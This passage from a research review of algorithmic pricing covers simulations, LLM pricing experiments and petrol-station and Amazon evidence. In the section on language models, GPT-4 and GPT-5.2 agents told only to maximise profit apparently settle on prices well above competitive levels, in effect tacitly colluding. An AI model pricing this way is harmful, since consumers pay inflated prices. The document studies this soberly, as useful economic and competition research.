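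However, Exp3 was competing against a Q-learning program that had not finished learning to punish price cuts. With the settings in this test, the program still picks its price at random about 70% of the time after 84,500 periods. Calvano and colleagues' finding that a rival has very little to gain by exploiting their programs applies only after learning is complete, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that the hard part for a firm is getting through the learning phase.

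Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, raise the related question of which algorithm a sensible firm would use. Standard Q-learning learns only from the price it charged. If a seller understands demand, charges 7 and sees its rival charge 8, it could also work out what it would have earned at 6. Asker and colleagues simulated identical products with a cost of 2 and a monopoly price of 10. When the programs ignored future profit, those that learned from every possible price quickly settled just above cost, while those that learned only from their own price stayed well above it. Telling a program only that demand falls as price rises was enough to bring prices down a lot.

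Programs that valued future profit kept prices above the competitive level even when they learned from every possible price, though prices were lower than under standard Q-learning. Threats to punish price cuts may therefore remain even when better learning removes the mistakes. Asker and colleagues also found that a significant part of the price increase did not come from punishment, because it appeared in programs that could not react to past prices. Calvano and colleagues found little such increase in their programs without memory, but they used differentiated products and far more experimentation.

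### Does a price war prove punishment?

Den Boer and colleagues also dispute the forced-cut test, and constructed a pair of pricing rules that would pass it without being a collusive equilibrium. Suppose that sellers A and B both charge the high price. If A undercuts B, B cuts its price for the next period and A keeps its own price low for that period, after which both return to the high price. When the test forces A to cut its price, A loses money overall, so B appears to have deterred it from undercutting. But B could undercut A forever, because A never responds.

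In the two-price simulations, 53% of pairs settled on rules that were not best replies to each other. Both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, far more often than the collusive arrangements alone could explain.

So a price war after a forced cut does not prove that both sellers are deterring each other. But pairs like A and B don't explain the original results well. If they were common, about half the forced cuts would fall on the seller that can undercut freely, and many cuts would be profitable. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, fewer than 5% were. Den Boer and colleagues accept that much of the high pricing with 15 prices may be collusive. They object that the test doesn't establish this, and that "systematically" is the wrong word for programs that often reach other outcomes.

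### Training before launch

A firm could train its program in a simulated market before using it in a real one, since a run of hundreds of thousands of periods takes only seconds of computing time. But a program learns to coordinate with a particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below the old level in less than a tenth of the original time. Even a tenth of 400,000 periods is about 110 years if prices change daily, or four and a half months if they change every five minutes.

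These new partners had trained in the same simulated market, which makes the test fairly easy. Den Boer and colleagues point out that a firm has to learn from real customers what they will pay. They also cite Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), who found that collusion breaks down when programs move from the training environment to the market.

Real markets also change while the programs are running. When Calvano and colleagues had a competitor enter and leave at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average, the programs' profit gain fell below 60%, and punishments became mild enough that undercutting was often profitable. They did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs, which could make collusion even harder to sustain, because the firm's rival cannot tell whether a price cut reflects lower costs or an attempt to take its customers.

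### Language models as price-setters

A large language model is trained on text, not on a market, before it sets any prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into Calvano and colleagues' market. In each period, each model received up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, plus notes it had written for itself. It was not told the demand formula or that its competitor was a computer program. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation.

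Each run lasted 300 periods, and the last 50 counted as the outcome. The economists compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. In the first, they repeated that profit was important. In the second, they pointed out that a seller usually sells more by charging less than a competitor. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions. With the first, the sellers earned close to the full monopoly profit, and some charged more than the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

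Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the instructions that stressed profit. The problem was smaller but remained, with an average price of 1.79 and a profit gain of about 43%.

The models' notes suggest a reason, since nearly every sentence that mentioned price wars recommended avoiding them. To test whether this mattered, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the model set the next price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up, and fell by about the same amount when the sentence recommended undercutting instead.

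The evidence that the language models punish price cuts is weaker. With the profit-focused instructions, a model lowered its price by about 0.01 in the next period for each 0.10 that its competitor had cut. With the other instructions, the response was only about 0.002. By contrast, Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs cut their prices by 13% even after a small undercut. Telling the language models to prefer earlier profit to later profit made no difference to prices, whereas Q-learning programs largely stopped colluding when they were set to favour earlier profit. The language models may therefore be keeping prices high because of a general tendency to avoid price wars, whether or not their competitor would start one.

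Either way, the objection about speed doesn't apply to them. 300 periods last ten months if sellers set prices daily, and less than two weeks if they set them hourly. The models also keep prices high despite some differences between sellers. When Fish and colleagues gave the two models different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price, though the one told about undercutting charged less and earned more than its competitor. The market was still simple, always with two sellers and usually with steady demand.

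Other results are mixed. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann also found prices above the competitive level in a two-seller market, and the outcome depended on whether the simulation ran in English or Portuguese. In *Experimental Evidence on How Gen AI Pricing Agents Compete—or Collude*, Bagaria, Wai and colleagues found that advanced models priced at competitive levels. Their test was small and appeared on a consultancy's blog, so it carries less weight, but it suggests that the result may depend on the model and the setup.

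Den Boer and colleagues' objection about identical software is also less reassuring here, because many firms could end up using the same model without any agreement. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) analysed two sellers who rely on the same model. The model has some tendency to recommend high prices, and this tendency changes as the developer retrains it. If the model's recommendations follow the tendency only loosely, prices become competitive in the long run. If they follow it closely enough, the market can settle at either competitive or collusive prices, depending on where it starts. Settings that make a model's answers more consistent can push it past this threshold, and a firm might choose them just because it wants reliable software.

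## Evidence from petrol stations and online shops

Economists running a simulation know which program each seller uses and can read its records, but in a real market they usually see only prices and often can't tell which sellers use software. The best-known attempt to measure the software's effect in a real market is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), which studies German petrol stations. It found that profit margins in markets with two or three stations rose when every station adopted pricing software, but not when only some did.

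Germany suits this kind of study because, since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to the federal cartel office in real time. The authorities were worried about tacit collusion and wanted drivers to find cheap petrol through apps and satnavs. The same data let a rival's software detect a price cut almost immediately. The economists used nationwide prices from 2016 to 2018. According to trade publications, pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017.

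### Working out who had the software

No public record shows which stations bought software, or when, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four economists on the study, describe the final method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The method tracks how often a station changes its price in a day, how fast it reacts to competitors, and how it responds to changes in the oil price and in the local weather.

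A statistical test identified the week with the sharpest break between earlier and later behaviour for each habit at each station. A single break could have many causes, such as a new manager, so the economists counted a station as an adopter only if its breaks in at least two habits fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

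The test picks a week even for a station whose pricing barely changed, so some stations could qualify by chance. The clustering of the chosen weeks in summer 2017 is the best sign that the method detects real adoption. Random errors would mostly make adopters and non-adopters look more alike, which would make any effect harder to detect. A more serious error would occur if some stations sped up their pricing because local competition had changed, since the method could then count them as adopters.

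Even with perfect records of adoption, a before-and-after comparison could mislead. If stations buy software when local business is already improving, their margins will rise afterwards even if the software has no effect. Economists deal with this by looking for an instrument, which is something that makes adoption more likely but has no other connection to the station's margins.

Assad and colleagues used brands' decisions to adopt the software, because a brand's decision makes its stations more likely to have it for reasons unrelated to their local markets. A brand's headquarters can subsidise new technology or train stations to use it, as brands had done with electronic payments. Headquarters' decisions are not public either, so the economists used the share of a brand's stations that seemed to have adopted the software.

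This works only if the brand did not change something else that affects margins at the same time, such as its general pricing policy. In an earlier draft under the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) also used local broadband quality as an instrument, because most of the software runs online. The estimates were similar, though somewhat larger.

### What happened to margins

Adopting a pricing algorithm raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 15% on average. Margins did not change significantly at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins did not change if only some of the stations adopted.

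Margins rose by 36% when all the stations adopted pricing algorithms, according to *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader* (2024), a review for the Swedish competition authority by Friberg, an economist at the Stockholm School of Economics. Friberg puts the increase at 3.1 cents a litre, or about €1.55 on a 50-litre tank. Clark and Ershov describe the same result as "almost 40 percent", and MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a notice for a webinar by Ershov, gives 30%.

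The estimates also moved between drafts, starting with a 2020 version by Assad and co-authors:

| Version | Average rise in margin | Rise where all local competitors adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 draft | 9% | 28% |
| January 2021 draft | 9% | 38% |
| Final version | 15% | 36% |

This may be partly because the economists changed how they identified adopters. The January 2021 draft used three pricing habits, including the average size of price changes, and classed about 30% of stations as adopters. The pattern across markets stayed the same, which is more reassuring than any single figure.

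That pattern is the main evidence that the software affected competition. If it raised margins just by predicting demand better, a station with no competitors should benefit too. In the 2021 draft, the highest prices at such stations fell slightly after adoption. However, only 526 of the 14,565 stations had no local competitor, so the study could have missed a modest increase. The largest effect comes from a subset of the two-station and three-station markets, which contain 1,578 and 2,637 stations respectively, together only 29% of Germany's stations.

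### Did the software learn to punish?

Once all the stations in a small market had adopted pricing programs, each became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut within five minutes. The economists found no similar change in responses to price rises. In two-station markets, the more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. In the 2021 draft, margins took about a year to start rising. In the final version, according to Friberg, they rose gradually and the increase took more than a year to reach its full size. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the competitor always follows.

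This closely but imperfectly resembles the learned punishment in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. The study classifies stations as adopters partly because they react quickly to competitors, so it would tend to find faster reactions after adoption whatever the software did. The difference between responses to cuts and responses to rises is more informative because it isn't part of that classification. A station in ordinary competition would also cut its price after a competitor did, but it would tend to follow rises as well.

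Matching a price cut is also milder than the response in the simulations, where the rival answered even a small cut with a much larger one. Clark and Ershov call the German behaviour only "somewhat analogous" to punishment or price-matching strategies.

The timing is harder to reconcile, because Q-learning with hourly price changes would take about a century to settle, while German margins rose within a year or two. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, narrowed the gap with a more modern learning method called soft actor-critic. Q-learning treats prices of 1.50 and 1.51 as unrelated options. Frick's programs use neural networks, so each result also changes their estimates for similar prices. They explore more where their estimates are less certain.

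In the same kind of simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used, Frick's programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. In 36% of Frick's tests, punishment made a one-period price cut unprofitable. If sellers set one price an hour, 50,000 periods would take almost six years. Real software might reach collusive prices sooner because, according to its vendors, it trains on past data before it sets any prices. A slow rise in margins doesn't prove that a program was learning. Frick notes that human sellers in an earlier study of petrol retailing also took a couple of years to start colluding.

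Friberg raises the simpler possibility that many German stations used software with fixed rules written by a programmer. A rule such as "match the nearest competitor's price cut at once" involves no learning, but it removes most of the reward for undercutting, because a station that cuts its price gains customers for five minutes instead of, say, a day. Fixed rules explain the fast matching better than the delay, because someone, or some program, would still have had to discover over the following year that higher prices were now safe.

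Assad and colleagues also mention the "correlated algorithmic 'mistakes'" described by Hansen, Misra and Pai. That account fits the differences between markets quite well. Two programs might experiment in step, but a lone adopter is unlikely to do so with a human manager, and a station with no competitor has nobody to move in step with. However, a program that ignores its competitors cannot respond to their price cuts within five minutes, and vendors say their software can take competitors' prices into account.

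The two explanations could overlap. Hansen and colleagues' programs underestimate how many customers undercutting would gain, but at a petrol station whose competitor matches every cut within minutes, undercutting really does gain few customers. The competitor's reaction makes the two prices move together, and a program that learns only from its own profits could respond to that reaction without representing it as a threat.

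The German evidence fits programs that react quickly to competitors better than programs that ignore each other, but it cannot show whether a program learned that reaction or a programmer wrote it. To find out, economists would need records of who adopted which software and when, plus either the software's code or an experiment like Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut. Assad and colleagues had none of these, and they say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand.

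### Petrol prices in Germany since the study

German stations have continued to change their prices more often. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Competition conditions in the refining and wholesale of fuels* (2025), they made four or five changes a day in 2014 and 18 a day in early 2024. A 2026 briefing from the Bundestag's research service, *Aufsicht über die Kraftstoffpreise*, puts the average at 22. The Bundeskartellamt found that drivers had become less likely to buy when prices dipped, and it called for further study of the frequent changes. Its announcement did not mention pricing software.

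A German law that took effect in April 2026 allows petrol stations to raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but to cut them at any time.

The law could either increase or reduce collusion. If a station undercuts its competitor and the competitor matches the cut, they can no longer raise their prices a few minutes later and must wait until noon. This makes undercutting less attractive, but it also makes retaliation more expensive. The law also makes all stations raise their prices at the same time, and this kind of common schedule can keep prices high in Light and Wang's model. The date of the change is public, so economists won't have to infer it from the prices.

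### Swedish stations with known adoption dates

Friberg had better information about Swedish stations because companies told the Swedish authority which pricing tools they used and when they had started using them. The data cover the four big fuel chains from January 2021 to August 2023. Three of them used pricing algorithms, mostly with fixed rules, and the fourth set prices by hand.

One chain began using artificial intelligence at a handful of stations in 2022. Those stations changed prices much more often and by smaller amounts than comparable stations, and their margins were slightly lower on average. Friberg (2025) adds in *Pricing Algorithms* that they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand, which suggests that the software was responding to customers.

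This is consistent with the German study, which also found no increase in margins when only some stations in a market adopted algorithmic pricing. The Swedish trial was small and recent, and Friberg warns that harm to competition might appear only after longer use or when several such programs compete with each other. The Swedish Competition Authority (2024) is also concerned that competition could weaken if this kind of pricing spreads.

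Friberg also looked at stations with only one competitor within ten minutes' drive. Those with rule-based software reacted faster to price cuts than those with manual pricing. So simple rules can produce quick responses like those Assad and colleagues saw in Germany, although Sweden lacks Germany's automatic price feed and staff there probably have to check competitors' prices themselves.

### Prices on Amazon

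Hansen, Misra and Pai looked for signs of their mechanism on Amazon. They used prices that other researchers had collected every 25 minutes for best-selling products, over about twelve weeks in 2014 and six weeks in 2015. For each product, they picked the two highest-listed sellers with Prime shipping, so that differences in delivery would not distort the comparison. They kept the 830 products for which both sellers' prices varied.

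For many products on Amazon, the correlation between the two sellers' prices was close to 0, and for many others it was close to 1. Prices in the noisy and quiet simulations split in much the same way.

The mechanism also predicts higher prices where demand is steadier. Hansen and colleagues had no sales figures, so they used the number of new customer reviews per day as a stand-in and measured how much it varied. For the typical product, the top two sellers' average price was $1.04 lower than that of all the other sellers. In the quarter of products with the steadiest flow of reviews, the top two sellers' prices were higher relative to the other sellers' prices and more closely correlated with each other.

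The products that look steady on the review measure may just be slower sellers, which could have higher relative prices for other reasons. A product that gets one review a month will show less day-to-day variation than one that gets fifty a day, even if demand for the popular product is steadier in proportion to its sales.

Prices can also move together because sellers face the same costs or run promotions at the same time. Hansen and colleagues checked whether the correlation came from software that tracks competitors. The researchers who collected the data had flagged sellers that appeared to use such software. The median correlation was 0.54 for pairs with no flagged seller, 0.22 for pairs with one and 0.14 for pairs with two. This makes price-tracking software an unlikely cause, but it doesn't show that the other sellers used bandit algorithms, since some may have set prices by hand.

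Hansen and colleagues point out that they could not observe the sellers' algorithms, the sellers' costs or demand for each product, and that the products were not a random sample. They therefore call the patterns consistent with their mechanism but do not claim that it caused them. That caution seems right. These limits make the Amazon evidence much weaker than the German evidence, which at least compares stations before and after a likely change in technology.

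### Separate programs or one shared vendor?

Two petrol stations that both adopt pricing software may have bought it from the same company. Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems. Assad and colleagues could not see which product a station used. The largest effect they found could therefore come from separate programs that learned to collude, from two copies of one program, or from a vendor that used data from both stations.

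Clark and Ershov recommend a census of petrol-pricing software to settle this. A vendor that gathers data from all its customers and passes information between them could act as the hub of a cartel, even if the stations never contact each other. There is no such hub when stations use separate programs that read public prices.

A vendor might harm competition without passing on anyone's data. Harrington (2020), in *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition*, modelled an outside developer whose algorithm lets firms adjust prices to rapid changes in demand. In the model, the algorithm's design weakened competition even if only one firm adopted it, and weakened it further as more firms did. The German results only partly fit this prediction, since margins rose when all the stations in a small market adopted but not when only some did.

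The comparison is more direct in Sweden, because Friberg knew which vendor each chain used. Two of the chains used the same algorithm and a third used a different one. In markets with two stations, prices were similar whether or not the stations shared an algorithm. Friberg compared different places rather than the same places before and after a change, so the result can't rule out an effect of sharing an algorithm.

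People can also use software to carry out a price agreement they have already made. Friberg recounts the case of David Topkins, who worked for a company that sold posters on Amazon's marketplace. According to the charges, he and his competitors agreed on prices directly, and he then wrote code to make the pricing software follow the agreement. This was an ordinary cartel that used software, so it provides little evidence about how independent programs behave.

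The lawsuits over American rents and hotel rooms also mostly concern a shared vendor. Proof that a vendor pooled confidential data would not show that separate programs can raise prices by themselves. Rules against sharing such data, like the terms of the RealPage settlement, would also do little about the behaviour Assad and colleagues found, because German law makes every petrol station's prices public.
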